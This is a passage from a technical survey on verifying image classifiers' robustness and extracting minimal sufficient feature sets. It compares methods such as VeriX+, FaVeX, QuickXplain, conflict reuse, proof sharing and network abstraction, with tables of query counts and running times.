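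De Palma and colleagues compared the rankings on four kinds of network. Two are fully connected, with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons each, and were trained in the ordinary way with a penalty on large weights. The other two are convolutional networks for colour images. They have 3 and 7 layers, with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs respectively, and were trained with methods designed to make their robustness provable. The verifier was OVAL, a branch-and-bound program that computes linear bounds on a GPU. The next table gives the average number of features left fixed.

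| Network and data | ε | VeriX | VeriX+ | FaVeX, linear bounds | FaVeX, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10, MNIST | 0.1 | 91 | 72 | 80 | 71 |
| 2×10, GTSRB | 0.05 | 737 | 357 | 352 | 356 |
| 2×50, MNIST | 0.2 | 94 | 77 | 102 | 83 |
| 2×50, GTSRB | 0.1 | 852 | 290 | 287 | 287 |
| 2×50, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 311 | 223 | 204 | 221 |
| 3-layer, MNIST | 0.25 | 283 | 247 | 290 | 255 |
| 3-layer, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 766 | 469 | 462 | 466 |
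| 7-layer, MNIST | 0.25 | 547 | 429 | 552 | 457 |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 945 | 736 | 733 | 729 |

The averages cover 100 images for the fully connected networks, but only ten for the 3-layer network and three for the 7-layer one. The averages for the convolutional networks include features that the verifier could not decide.

Replacing VeriX's ranking with one based on bounds makes a large difference on colour images. Whether the bound is on the score or the margin matters much less. De Palma and colleagues argue that the margin is the better choice because the verifier has to prove that the margin is positive. Their ranking performs better on all the colour datasets, but usually by 1% or 2%, and the VeriX+ ranking performs better on three of the four MNIST networks.

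Tighter bounds don't necessarily give a better order. On MNIST, orders based on plain intervals always beat those based on more precise linear bounds, possibly because a precise bound measures the effect of freeing a feature by itself, whereas the algorithm frees it together with many others. Computing any of these rankings takes little computation compared with the search that follows, so trying more than one is worthwhile if the size of the feature set matters.

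### Binary search over groups

If the prediction holds with 100 features free at once, a single query can replace 100. VeriX+ uses this in a binary search over blocks of consecutive features. In its simplest form, the search starts with all features as one group, in traversal order, and handles each group as follows:

1. Ask the verifier whether the prediction stays the same when the whole group is free along with all features freed so far.
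2. If the answer is "robust", free the whole group.
3. If the answer is "counterexample" and the group has only one feature, fix that feature.
4. If the answer is "counterexample" and the group has several features, split it in the middle. Handle the first half, then the second half, in the same way.

Testing features in groups returns the same set as the deletion algorithm does with the same order. By monotonicity, the verifier returns "robust" for a group exactly when the deletion algorithm would free every feature in it.

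With the order x3, x1, x2, the first query frees all three features and returns a counterexample. The second frees x3 and x1 and returns "robust". The third also frees x2 and fails, but it is unnecessary because it repeats the first. Whenever a group fails but its first half can be freed, freeing the second half as well must fail, so a program can skip that test.

The pseudocode that Elsaleh and colleagues print for their version wrongly fixes a whole group when the group's first half is a single feature that cannot be freed. Suppose the order is x1, x2, x3 and the first split separates x1 from the other two. The procedure frees x1, fails to free x2 and x3 together, and then fails to free x2 alone. It then fixes both x2 and x3, but goes on to test x3 and frees it, so x3 ends up in both the fixed and the free set. It should fix only x2, as their text describes. The FaVeX pseudocode has a similar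 misprint, halving the full list of features instead of the current group.

### Counting the queries

Suppose that k of n features stay fixed. A group fails exactly when it contains at least one of them, and each failed group with more than one feature leads to two further queries. The total is therefore

1 + 2 × (number of failed groups with more than one feature)

For an MNIST image, n is 784. On the 2×10 network k averaged about 71, and testing one by one takes 784 queries. The number of queries in a binary search depends on where the 71 features come in the order:

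- If they all come last, 75 groups fail, which gives 151 queries.
- If they are scattered at random, the average is about 546 queries. Skipping the unnecessary tests lowers this to about 456.
- In the worst case, all 127 groups on the first seven levels fail, and 71 groups fail on each of the next three. That makes 340 failed groups and 681 queries.

Grouping helps less as the number of fixed features, k, grows, because fewer groups are then free of them. If all 784 features stay fixed, every group fails and the search takes 1,567 queries, about twice as many as testing one by one. VeriX+ reduces this to 1,295 by splitting some groups without testing them first. Without this shortcut, grouping takes as many queries as testing one by one when about 127 features are fixed, if they are scattered at random in the order, or about 390 if they all come last. A good order therefore speeds up the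 search as well as making the set smaller.

### Switching back to single features

FaVeX runs the binary search only until a group of one feature fails, then tests the remaining features one by one. De Palma and colleagues found that long runs of freeable features were unlikely after that point. FaVeX also gives each group query a tenth of the usual time limit.

| Method, with 71 of 784 features fixed | Fixed features last | Scattered at random | Worst case |
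|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 784 | 784 | 784 |
| Binary search | 151 | about 546 | 681 |
| Binary search, then one by one | 85 | about 786 | 794 |

Because of the switch, FaVeX needs at most ten more queries than testing features one by one, however many features stay fixed. But it loses most of the benefit of testing in groups if a fixed feature comes early in the order, so it depends on a good ranking.

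De Palma and colleagues timed the methods on the same networks, using the same order for every method within a row. FaVeX also reuses work from earlier queries by keeping branches of the verifier's search tree and restricting the search for counterexamples to newly freed features. The column "Binary search with reuse" shows binary search with both kinds of reuse but without the switch. Times are average seconds per image.

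| Network and data | Features fixed | One by one | Binary search | Binary search with reuse | Full FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10, MNIST | 71 | 183 | 65 | 26 | 21 |
| 2×10, GTSRB | 352 | 518 | 345 | 56 | 26 |
| 2×50, MNIST | 83 | 243 | 146 | 58 | 48 |
| 2×50, GTSRB | 287 | 688 | 477 | 55 | 30 |
| 2×50, CIFAR-10 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 25 | 14 |
| 3-layer, MNIST | 255 | 1,165 | 1,027 | 728 | 613 |
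| 3-layer, CIFAR-10 | 462 | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | 457 | 7,980 | 9,165 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | 733 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

On the 2×10 MNIST network, grouping cut the time from 183 to 65 seconds, reusing earlier work cut it to 26, and the switch cut it to 21. The average set size stayed at 70.90. The switch saved between 14% and 54% of the time in every row.

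On the convolutional networks, testing features one by one was faster than plain binary search in three of four cases. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the sets, which forces the search to split most groups down to single features. The MNIST results fit the query counts well, since binary search was slightly faster when 255 of the 784 pixels stayed fixed and slower when 457 did.

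The running time also depends on how long each query takes. In the VeriX+ experiments, binary search reduced the time on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network from 1,153 to 371 seconds, even though 554 of 1,024 pixels stayed fixed. The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues ran the verifier once for each rival class, so a "robust" answer took nine runs and a counterexample often took fewer. Grouping mainly reduces the number of "robust" answers, so it removes the slower queries. On the 3-layer MNIST network of De Palma and colleagues, about half the features left fixed were ones the verifier could not decide. The failed queries were probably the slow ones there, and grouping adds more of them.

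### QuickXplain

QuickXplain is an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for problems with too many constraints to satisfy at once. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to feature sets, and Wu and colleagues reduced the number of queries in their adaptation. It splits a group in half and proceeds as follows:

1. Try to free the first half. If this works, continue with the second half.
2. Otherwise, try to free the second half while the first half is fixed. If this works, continue with the first half.
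3. If neither half can be freed as a whole, search the first half with the second half fixed. Then search the second half, keeping fixed only those features of the first half that could not be freed.

Unlike binary search, QuickXplain can free later features before earlier ones, which sometimes makes up for a poor order. With the order x2, x1, x3, the deletion algorithm returns {x1, x3}. QuickXplain first tries to free x2 and x1 together and fails. It then frees x3, fails to free x2, frees x1, and fixes x2, so it returns the smaller set {x2}. The result depends on where QuickXplain splits the group. If x2 were alone in the first half, QuickXplain would free it immediately and return {x1, x3}.

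For 784 features, QuickXplain needs 10 queries if it can free all of them and 1,566 if it can free none. In the VeriX+ experiments, it helped most with the older ranking. Compared with binary search, it reduced the average set on a fully connected traffic-sign network from 529 to 485 pixels but increased the time from 234 to 287 seconds. With the VeriX+ ranking, it reduced the average set on the same network only from 333.6 to 333.4 pixels and increased the time from 150 to 196 seconds. QuickXplain is therefore hardly worth using when a good ranking is available.

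### Running several verifiers at once

Testing features one by one is hard to parallelize because each query depends on the previous answer. Another method searches directly for the next feature that must stay fixed. For any order, the longest run of features from the front that can be free together is followed by a feature that must be fixed. Binary search finds this feature in about 10 queries for 784 features, so finding 71 fixed features takes about 710 queries.

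In 2024, Izza and colleagues used a search of this kind, called dichotomic search. Wu and colleagues criticise it for restarting from the beginning of the order after finding each fixed feature. They report that in Izza and colleagues' experiments, it always needed more queries than there were features. This is consistent with the count, which exceeds the number of features once more than about 78 of 784 features stay fixed.

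However, the search is easy to speed up with more processors. With 59 verifiers, one could test 59 run lengths at once. The first round would leave at most 14 candidates for the next fixed feature, and a second round would identify it. Finding 71 fixed features would then take about 142 rounds instead of 784 successive queries. This reduces the number of successive steps by a factor of only about 5.5 while using 59 times the hardware, and each round lasts until the slowest useful answer arrives.

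*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes SwiftCXp, a parallel algorithm that searches for minimal contrastive sets instead of minimal sufficient ones. In the paper's tests, SwiftCXp used 60 processor cores, one for each verifier and one to coordinate them, while dichotomic search used two. Both methods took their feature order from VeriX's ranking.

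## Reusing work from earlier queries

A good order and group testing reduce the number of queries. Reusing work from earlier queries can also reduce the time spent on each one, because all the queries in a search are closely related. Most verifiers instead start each query from scratch.

A verifier can reuse proofs and hints from earlier queries. If it has proved that part of the region contains no counterexample, it can skip that part in the next query. The proof must still be valid for the new query, or the verifier may wrongly return "robust". Hints include which ReLUs were worth splitting and which input came closest to changing the prediction. When it uses a hint, the verifier still checks everything, so a bad hint can slow it down but cannot make the answer wrong.

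### Learned conflicts

When branch-and-bound closes a branch, it has proved that no counterexample has that branch's combination of ReLU phases (active or inactive). Elsaleh and colleagues call such a combination a conflict and save it for reuse in later queries.

In the running example with ε = 0.5 and every feature free, suppose the verifier splits on the ReLU in score B and starts with the active case. The margin there is at least 1.05 − 2ε = 0.05, so the verifier closes the branch and records the conflict "ReLU in score B active". In the inactive case it finds the counterexample (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and stops. If the search then tries ε = 0.45, the recorded conflict rules out the active case. The margin in the inactive case is at least 0.95 − 2ε = 0.05, so the verifier returns "robust" without splitting.

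On a larger network, a conflict usually involves several ReLUs, and a search can collect hundreds of conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues manage them with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of clauses. Each ReLU becomes a variable that is true if the ReLU is active. The conflict "r1 active, r2 inactive, r3 active" becomes the clause "r1 is inactive, or r2 is active, or r3 is inactive".

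At each node of the search tree, the verifier runs bound propagation as usual and then passes the phases it knows so far to the SAT solver. If those phases violate the clauses, the verifier closes the branch. If r1 is active and r2 is inactive, the clause forces r3 to be inactive, so the verifier gets that phase without a split.

Many conflicts are longer than necessary because Elsaleh and colleagues record every split on the closed branch, including those the proof did not need. Longer conflicts exclude fewer combinations. A conflict of two phases excludes a quarter of them, but one of 20 phases excludes only about one in a million. Finding shorter conflicts would take extra analysis, which they leave to future work.

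### Which queries can use a conflict

A conflict remains valid for any query on the same network whose region lies inside the earlier query's region. A counterexample with the conflict's phases in the smaller region would also lie in the larger one, where the verifier has proved that no such counterexample exists.

The later query must also look for the same change of prediction or a narrower one. A conflict from a query about all rival classes still holds in a query about one of them. But a conflict from a query about class 3 may not hold in a query about class 5, so systems that run one query per rival can't reuse conflicts across rivals.

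If the new region does not lie inside the old one, a conflict may still hold but is not guaranteed to. In the example, the input (0.8, 0.35, 0.65) is at distance 0.55 from the original. Score A is 0.4 there and score B is 0.45, so the input is a counterexample. The ReLU in score B is active at this input, and the conflict from ε = 0.5 rules out counterexamples with that ReLU active.

Reusing conflicts on a larger region can even make the verifier wrongly return "robust". Suppose x1 stays fixed at 0.8. At ε = 0.5, the verifier proves that the prediction holds whether the ReLU in score B is active or inactive, and records both phases as conflicts. Together, these conflicts exclude every input. If the verifier reused them at ε = 0.55, it would immediately return "robust" and miss the counterexample above.

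In a radius search, conflicts therefore pass only from larger radii to smaller ones. Elsaleh and colleagues let each trial inherit the conflicts from all earlier trials at larger radii. Useful conflicts come only from trials that ended in "counterexample" or "undecided", because every trial after a "robust" answer is at a larger radius. Conflicts from an undecided trial are valid because the verifier had finished the proof for each branch it closed. In the five-query search shown earlier, the first three trials returned "robust", so only the fifth could inherit conflicts.

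This limits how much the method can save, especially since a query leaves no conflicts if an attack finds a counterexample before any split.

The plain deletion algorithm cannot reuse conflicts. Each of its queries frees a feature that no earlier query freed, so its region never lies inside an earlier one. Group testing can reuse some conflicts, because the region for half a group lies inside the region for the whole group. When freeing a group fails, queries on smaller parts of that group can reuse the conflicts. After a success, the next query frees new features, so the conflicts no longer apply.

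The pseudocode of Elsaleh and colleagues discards some conflicts that it could keep. After a group and its first half have both failed, the search processes the first half and then the second. Conflicts from the whole group are still valid for the second half, because every feature freed in the meantime belongs to the group. But the pseudocode starts the second half with no inherited conflicts, which is safe but wasteful.

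The condition would also allow the two tasks to share conflicts, although Elsaleh and colleagues tested them separately. A radius query at ε = 0.3 lets every feature vary, so its region contains the region of any feature-set query on the same input at ε = 0.3 or less. A user who wants both results could compute the radius first and keep the conflicts from its failed queries for the feature-set search.

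### How much conflicts save

In Elsaleh and colleagues' MNIST radius experiment, described earlier, conflict reuse raised the number of finished searches from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. It also reduced the average time per input from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per input, but inherited conflicts closed a branch or fixed a phase only 8.2 times on average. A few such steps can still matter, because closing a branch near the top of the search tree removes everything below it.

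The gain for feature sets was much smaller. The experiment used a convolutional network and 1,000 traffic sign images from GTSRB, with freed features ranging over their whole domain. For 930 of the images, the failed queries produced no conflicts to reuse. One likely reason is that counterexamples are easy to find when features can vary so widely.

On the other 70 images, the average set found within the time limit had 844.21 features with conflict reuse and 848.52 without it, a reduction of about 0.5%. Reuse did not help for about the first 20 seconds, and the ordinary search sometimes had slightly smaller sets because it did not have to record conflicts. After that, the sets shrank a little faster with reuse.

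The speed-up of up to 1.9 times in the paper's abstract comes from a different task, splitting queries that time out. The verifier can halve the range of one input feature and try each half separately. Both halves lie inside the original region, so every conflict from the failed attempt still applies to them and to any halves they are split into.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Of 680 queries, 491 needed at least one split of the input range. For these, conflict reuse reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and the verifier solved all 491 instead of 489. These conditions are ideal for the method, because every new query lies inside one that has just failed. The docking system also has only four dimensions, few enough for splitting the input range to work well.

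### Restarting from the last search tree

A different kind of reuse is necessary when the region grows, which happens each time the verifier frees another feature. FaVeX, a system by De Palma and colleagues, saves the splits from the last query instead of its proofs.

The leaves (final branches) of a search tree together cover every combination of ReLU phases, whatever the region, so the next query can start from them instead of a single unsplit problem. The verifier computes a new bound on the margin for each leaf and splits any leaf where the bound is no longer positive.

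In the proof that {x2} is sufficient, the verifier computed three bounds, one for the whole region and one for each case of the ReLU in score B. If the next query started from the two cases, two bounds might be enough. In general, a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so starting from the old leaves saves almost half of the bound computations if none of those leaves needs another split. It saves less if many of them do, or if the new query would have needed fewer leaves when started from scratch.

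De Palma and colleagues adapted this idea from IVAN, a method for verifying networks that have changed slightly, which Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). For example, when a developer stores a network's weights at lower precision, the old proof no longer applies, but the same splits tend to work.

Before reusing the old tree, IVAN also measures how much each split raised the bound and removes splits that barely helped. When it has to split again, it prioritizes the effective ones. In a small example with four ReLUs, verification took nine bound computations from scratch, five when restarted from the leaves, and three when restarted from the pruned tree. Ugare and colleagues report an average speed-up of 2.4 times on updated MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. That figure does not apply to repeated queries on a fixed network, for which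 FaVeX uses only the restart.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, add a rule to first examine the old subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. Their tool, Olive, clearly beat earlier methods on queries that had a counterexample and matched IVAN on the rest. Olive is also designed for modified networks, but the same ordering would be safe on an unchanged one. The ordering might suit feature-set search, where the verifier needs a counterexample for every feature that stays fixed.

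Restarting is safe only if the saved leaves cover everything. The printed FaVeX pseudocode does not ensure this when a query times out. The branch that the verifier is working on is no longer on the list of unresolved branches, so the procedure saves the others and loses that one. A query that restarted from this list would never check the missing branch and could wrongly return "robust". The program that De Palma and colleagues describe avoids this problem because it never reuses the leaves of a query that timed out. In one-by-one testing, it starts from scratch after a timeout, since the old leaves would probably lead to another timeout. In group testing, it goes back to the leaves of the query before the one that timed out.

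FaVeX also discards the leaves when there are too many. A limit of 25 leaves made it faster on the 3-layer convolutional MNIST network (613 seconds per image, compared with 786 with no limit) but slower on the 2×50 GTSRB network (41 seconds, compared with 30). De Palma and colleagues tuned the limit on separate images, which is also sensible when using the method on a new network.

### Attacking only the newly freed feature

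Before splitting, a verifier runs an attack that normally searches all the freed features at once. FaVeX adds a narrower attack that starts from the lowest-margin point the previous attack found and changes only the newly freed features.

Suppose the verifier tries the features of the example in the order x1, x2, x3, with freed features ranging over [0, 1]. With x1 free, the lowest margin is 0.15, at (0, 0.9, 0.1). When the verifier frees x2 as well, the narrow attack leaves x1 at 0 and changes only x2. Setting x2 to 0 gives (0, 0, 0.1), which is a counterexample. The attack has to search only one dimension because the previous attack already found the worst value of x1.

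De Palma and colleagues run the narrow attack only if a short ordinary attack fails. The narrow attack starts from 128 points in parallel, including both ends of the allowed range, and takes ten gradient steps from each. It can miss a counterexample that requires different values for the features freed earlier, so if it fails, branch-and-bound continues as usual.

The next table shows how the two hints affect the time per image. The first column is plain binary search over groups, and each later column adds one technique to the one before.

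| Network and data | Binary search | With leaf reuse | With narrow attack too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×50, GTSRB | 476.55 s | 275.47 s | 55.40 s |
| 2×50, CIFAR-10 | 197.55 s | 110.91 s | 25.13 s |
| 3-layer, MNIST | 1,026.67 s | 1,040.82 s | 727.94 s |
| 3-layer, CIFAR-10 | 1,367.25 s | 1,374.40 s | 1,334.00 s |
| 7-layer, MNIST | 9,165.06 s | 9,116.13 s | 5,406.70 s |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | 8,284.12 s | 8,231.01 s | 8,304.52 s |

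On the two fully connected networks, leaf reuse made the search about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, close to the factor of two expected from the node count. Adding the attack made it a further four to five times as fast. The table omits the 2×10 networks and the 2×50 MNIST network because FaVeX does not reuse leaves on them. It passes their queries to a mixed-integer programming solver before making any splits of its own, so the savings from reuse reported for them in the previous section come entirely from the attack.

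Leaf reuse made almost no difference on the convolutional networks. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the much larger number of ReLUs, which makes a split that helped with one query unlikely to help with the next. The attack still cut the time by 30% to 41% on the two convolutional MNIST networks. On the 7-layer one, it also raised the average number of features with a counterexample from 151 to 196. On CIFAR-10 the attack had little effect, perhaps because the search on the 7-layer network already found counterexamples for most of the features it could not free.

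For feature-set extraction, the narrow attack is therefore the technique to try first. It gave the largest savings, needs no changes to the verifier's proof procedure and, unlike learned conflicts, works when features are freed one at a time. Leaf reuse is worth adding on small networks. In principle it could also speed up a radius search, since the leaves cover every combination of phases at any ε, but De Palma and colleagues tested it only on feature sets.

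### Sharing proofs between inputs

All these methods work with one input at a time. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) introduced proof sharing, which can also reuse a proof for a different input. This is possible because two regions that are far apart at the input may still produce overlapping values deeper in the network.

Bound propagation gives a box of possible neuron values after each layer. Suppose the verifier has proved that every point in one such box leads to class A, and saves the box as a template. If the box for a later query fits inside the template at the same layer, the prediction holds for that query too, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

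In the running example, the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) gives values between 0.8 and 1.5 for the first ReLU and between 0 and 0.3 for the second. The margin is the first value minus the second minus 0.25, so it is at least 0.25 throughout the box formed by these two ranges. If the first range starts at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the margin is still at least 0.05, and this larger box becomes the template.

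The ball of radius 0.1 around a different input, (0.4, 0.9, 0.2), does not overlap the first ball, because x1 is at most 0.5 in the new ball and at least 0.6 in the first. But in the new ball, the output of the first ReLU is between 0.6 and 1, and the output of the second is always 0. Both ranges fit inside the template, so the verifier can return "robust" without computing the scores.

Fischer and colleagues tested how often the boxes from L∞ balls with ε = 0.1 contained the boxes for changes to a 2-by-2-pixel patch, where each pixel could take any value. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust, 61% of the patch boxes fitted after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. Fitting becomes more likely with depth partly because bound propagation makes the boxes wider at each layer. However, a match at a deep layer saves less work because few layers remain.

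Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. For a network with L layers of equal cost and a template after layer k, their model gives

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

Here ρ is the fraction of queries that fit a template, and c is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of ordinary verification time. For a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer and c = 0.1, verification is about 1.9 times as fast as without templates if 80% of the queries fit, and about 3% slower if only 10% fit.

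Whether queries fit a template depends largely on which ReLUs can change phase within a region. If a ReLU can change phase in any query a template covers, the template must allow that change too. When different queries affect different ReLUs, a template that covers them all has so many undecided phases that the verifier can no longer prove anything about it. Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of ReLUs that keep a constant phase across a set of queries, and find that templates are unlikely to save time when this share is low.

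FastCert first tests a small sample of queries, then chooses the layers for the templates, or uses no templates if they seem unlikely to help. On queries that let an attacker change a few pixels arbitrarily, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

Proof sharing is less useful for radii and feature sets than these experiments might suggest. It speeds up only "robust" answers that bound propagation can prove without splitting. Earlier studies spread the time spent computing up to four templates over a few hundred queries on one input, whereas a radius search makes only about ten. A feature-set search makes hundreds of queries, but many of them free a large share of the features, which makes their boxes too wide to fit a template. The most promising use is computing quick certified lower bounds for many similar inputs, which might all share one set of templates.

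## When the verifier cannot decide

The deletion algorithm assumes a verifier that settles every query, but on larger networks many queries end in "undecided". As long as the program doesn't treat "undecided" as proof either way, the results of both tasks are weaker but not wrong.

### What each result is still worth

When the verifier cannot decide, the radius is known only to within an interval. In the running example, a verifier that uses only interval bounds certifies radii up to 0.283, and a good attack finds a counterexample at 0.475. Every query between the two comes back undecided, so further trials cannot narrow the gap. The user can still report the two values as lower and upper bounds on ε*.

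In the feature-set task, a feature stays fixed if the verifier cannot decide whether it can be freed. The table shows the deletion algorithm with the same interval bounds. The algorithm tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, and freed features range over [0, 1].

| Feature tried | Held fixed | Lower bound on margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3 | 0.05 | x1 free |
| x2 | x3 | −0.35 | x2 stays fixed |
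| x3 | x2 | −0.85 | x3 stays fixed |

The result is {x2, x3}. It is sufficient because the algorithm freed x1 only after a proof, but it is not minimal because {x2} is also sufficient.

The two failures look the same but have different causes. The input (0, 0, 0.1) shows that x2 must stay fixed once x1 is free, whereas x3 stays fixed only because the bound is loose. Running an attack after each failed proof can often distinguish these cases. If the attack finds a counterexample for a feature, that feature belongs to every sufficient subset of the returned set, so only the undecided features can be superfluous. If c features have counterexamples and u are undecided, the smallest sufficient subset of the returned set has between c and c + u features, which here means one or two. Both c and u are worth reporting separately, like the two ends of the radius interval.

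An undecided answer can also affect the algorithm's later decisions. The algorithm keeps the undecided feature fixed while it tests all later ones, so it may free features that it would otherwise have had to keep. The final set is then not simply a minimal set with a few extra features.

### Time limits and early stopping

Without a time limit on each query, one hard query can stall the whole search. With a limit of T seconds, testing n features one by one takes at most nT seconds. For 784 pixels and a one-minute limit, that is still up to 13 hours. De Palma and colleagues allowed 60 or 300 seconds per query, depending on the network.

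To use the time better, one can run the deletion algorithm with a short time limit first and then retry only the undecided features with a longer one. Features with counterexamples need no second test, because their counterexamples remain valid. If the second pass decides every remaining query, the result is minimal.

One can also stop a query once the verifier seems unlikely to finish before the time limit. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, train a classifier to predict this. Unsolved queries take a lot of time. On one benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 193 of 500 queries in 51.7 GPU-hours, or about ten minutes for each of the 307 it did not solve. On another, it solved 918 of 929 in 1.5 hours.

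The verifier pauses at regular checkpoints, where a classifier predicts whether the query will time out. Each checkpoint has its own classifier, trained on queries that ran for the full time. Its inputs include features of the query, such as the margin at the original input, the first lower bound, the lowest margin an attack reached and the number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. They also include measures of progress, such as the current bounds, the number of branches and the share of them already proved. If the classifier's confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold θ, the program stops and returns "undecided". A threshold of 0.5 saves the most time, while 0.99 abandons the fewest solvable queries.

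Kaulen and colleagues report that this cut total running time by 64% on average while solving about as many queries. They tested it on ordinary robustness queries with a fixed ε. It may also suit feature-set searches, because one image supplies hundreds of training queries on the same network, but the classifier would probably need the number of free features as an input. A wrong prediction doesn't affect soundness, but it leaves one feature fixed unnecessarily or widens the radius interval.

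### Letting the undecided features vary

On large networks, even counterexamples become hard to find. With only the proved features free, there may be too little room to change the prediction, or too little for an attack to find a way. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose verifier-optimal explanations, in which the undecided features vary as well. FaVeX sorts the features into three groups:

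- features it has proved it can free;
- features with a counterexample;
- undecided features.

To test a new feature, it frees that feature together with the first and third groups. The explanation consists of the features with a counterexample and the undecided features. It is sufficient because the proofs cover every feature outside it.

The next table compares this with the standard method, which keeps undecided features fixed. Both methods used FaVeX with a 60-second limit per query. As before, the averages cover only ten images (3-layer) or three (7-layer).

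| Network and data | Standard: fixed features | Standard: time | Verifier-optimal: with counterexample | Verifier-optimal: undecided | Verifier-optimal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer, MNIST | 248 | 2,690 s | 160 | 94 | 613 s |
| 3-layer, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 8,984 s | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s |
| 7-layer, MNIST | 452 | 14,318 s | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 25,487 s | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

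The standard method found no counterexample on any of these networks, so all the features it fixed were undecided, even after up to seven hours per image. The new method took between about a fifth and a third of that time in three of the four rows and an eighth in the other, and its sets were at most 3% larger. For one handwritten digit, the full set covered much of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples covered a small part and suggested how the digit could turn into another.

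These counterexamples prove less than those in the deletion algorithm because they may also change undecided features. In the running example at ε = 0.5, with the order x3, x1, x2, a verifier that combines interval bounds with an attack frees x3 but cannot decide x1. The standard method then fixes x1 and tests x2. The margin is at least 0.05, so x2 becomes free and the result is {x1}, which happens to be minimal. The verifier-optimal method lets x1 vary while testing x2, finds the counterexample (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and keeps x2, so it returns the larger set {x1, x2}.

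The nine-feature example in the paper shows the same effect, where the standard method frees feature 8 and the new one does not. This conflicts with the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier cannot free any further feature by itself. The algorithm never checks this requirement, but a second pass could, by fixing the undecided features again and retrying the others.

The method can free almost no features after its first undecided answer, because every later test covers a larger region than the one the verifier has just failed to decide. If such a test succeeded, it would prove that all the undecided features could be free as well. The small increase in set size therefore reflects the traversal order, which had already put most of the freeable features first.

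If all the undecided features can be free together with the proved ones, the features with counterexamples form a minimal sufficient set. This holds in the example because {x2} suffices. One long query at the end, with only the features with counterexamples fixed, may prove that the rest can be free. If it returns a counterexample instead, at least one undecided feature has to stay in the set.

### Explaining a smaller network

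Another response is to make the queries easier. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues replace the network with a smaller one that outputs a range of scores, which always contains the original scores. They call this abstraction.

The construction removes some neurons from a layer. For each removed neuron, it computes an interval that contains every value the neuron can take in the query's region, multiplies that interval by the neuron's outgoing weights, and adds the results to the constants of the next layer, so those constants become intervals too.

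For example, let x1 range over [0, 1] while x2 and x3 stay fixed. The ReLU in score B then outputs at most 0.1. The smaller network drops this ReLU and gives score B as the interval [0, 0.1]. Score A is at least 0.15, so the margin is at least 0.05 for every value in that interval, and the verifier can free x1.

Sufficiency carries over to the original network for the same reason. Take any input in the region. After each layer, the original neuron values lie inside the sets that the smaller network computes: this is true at the input, and each step either applies the same operation to a set that contains the true values or replaces a neuron by an interval that contains its value. The true scores therefore lie inside the final set. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every rival, the predicted class also wins in the original network. (Bassan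 and colleagues accept equality here. If a tie counts as a change, the inequality has to be strict.)

The argument requires intervals computed for the current region. When the search frees another feature, the removed neurons may take new values, so the program has to rebuild the smaller network.

The converse fails. To test whether {x2} is sufficient, the program has to widen score B to [0, 1]. The smaller network then allows class B to win at (0, 0.9, 1), with a score of 1 against 0.15. The original network gives class B a score of 0 there. When this happens, the program refines the smaller network, which means that it puts some neurons back and repeats the query. For each feature, the algorithm works as follows:

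1. Build a smaller network for the region in which this feature is also free.
2. If the verifier returns "robust", free the feature.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If the prediction changes, keep the feature fixed.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, restore some neurons and go back to step 2.

In the experiments, the first network kept 10% of the neurons, and each refinement restored another 10%. Queries for later features start with the last network size that worked, because queries become harder as more features are free.

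With CORA as the verifier, refinement reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 on traffic signs. The perturbations were small, with ε set to 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for the other two datasets. Refinement also produced smaller sets under a time limit. After 100 seconds, the average MNIST set had 204 pixels with refinement and 409 without it.

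Changing the network's size during the search matters. When Bassan and colleagues kept the MNIST network at one size throughout, the sets after 100 seconds averaged 507 pixels with 10% of the neurons, 286 with 50% and 373 with 90%. The smallest network gave bounds that were too loose, and the largest took too long to verify in the time allowed.

The paper's proof that the final set is minimal assumes that the verifier can decide the last query, which runs on the full network. If it can't, the feature stays fixed and, as before, minimality is no longer guaranteed. The method gives the verifier more chances to avoid this, because a proof on a smaller network counts even if the same query on the original network would time out.

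### Freeing many features with one bound

Testing all features in parallel and freeing every one that passes is unsound. In the example, x1 and x2 each pass when freed alone, but the input (0, 0, 0.1) changes both and changes the prediction. Features can still be fixed in parallel. If each of several features has a counterexample when added to the same free set, all of them have to stay fixed, and an attack can search for these counterexamples in parallel.

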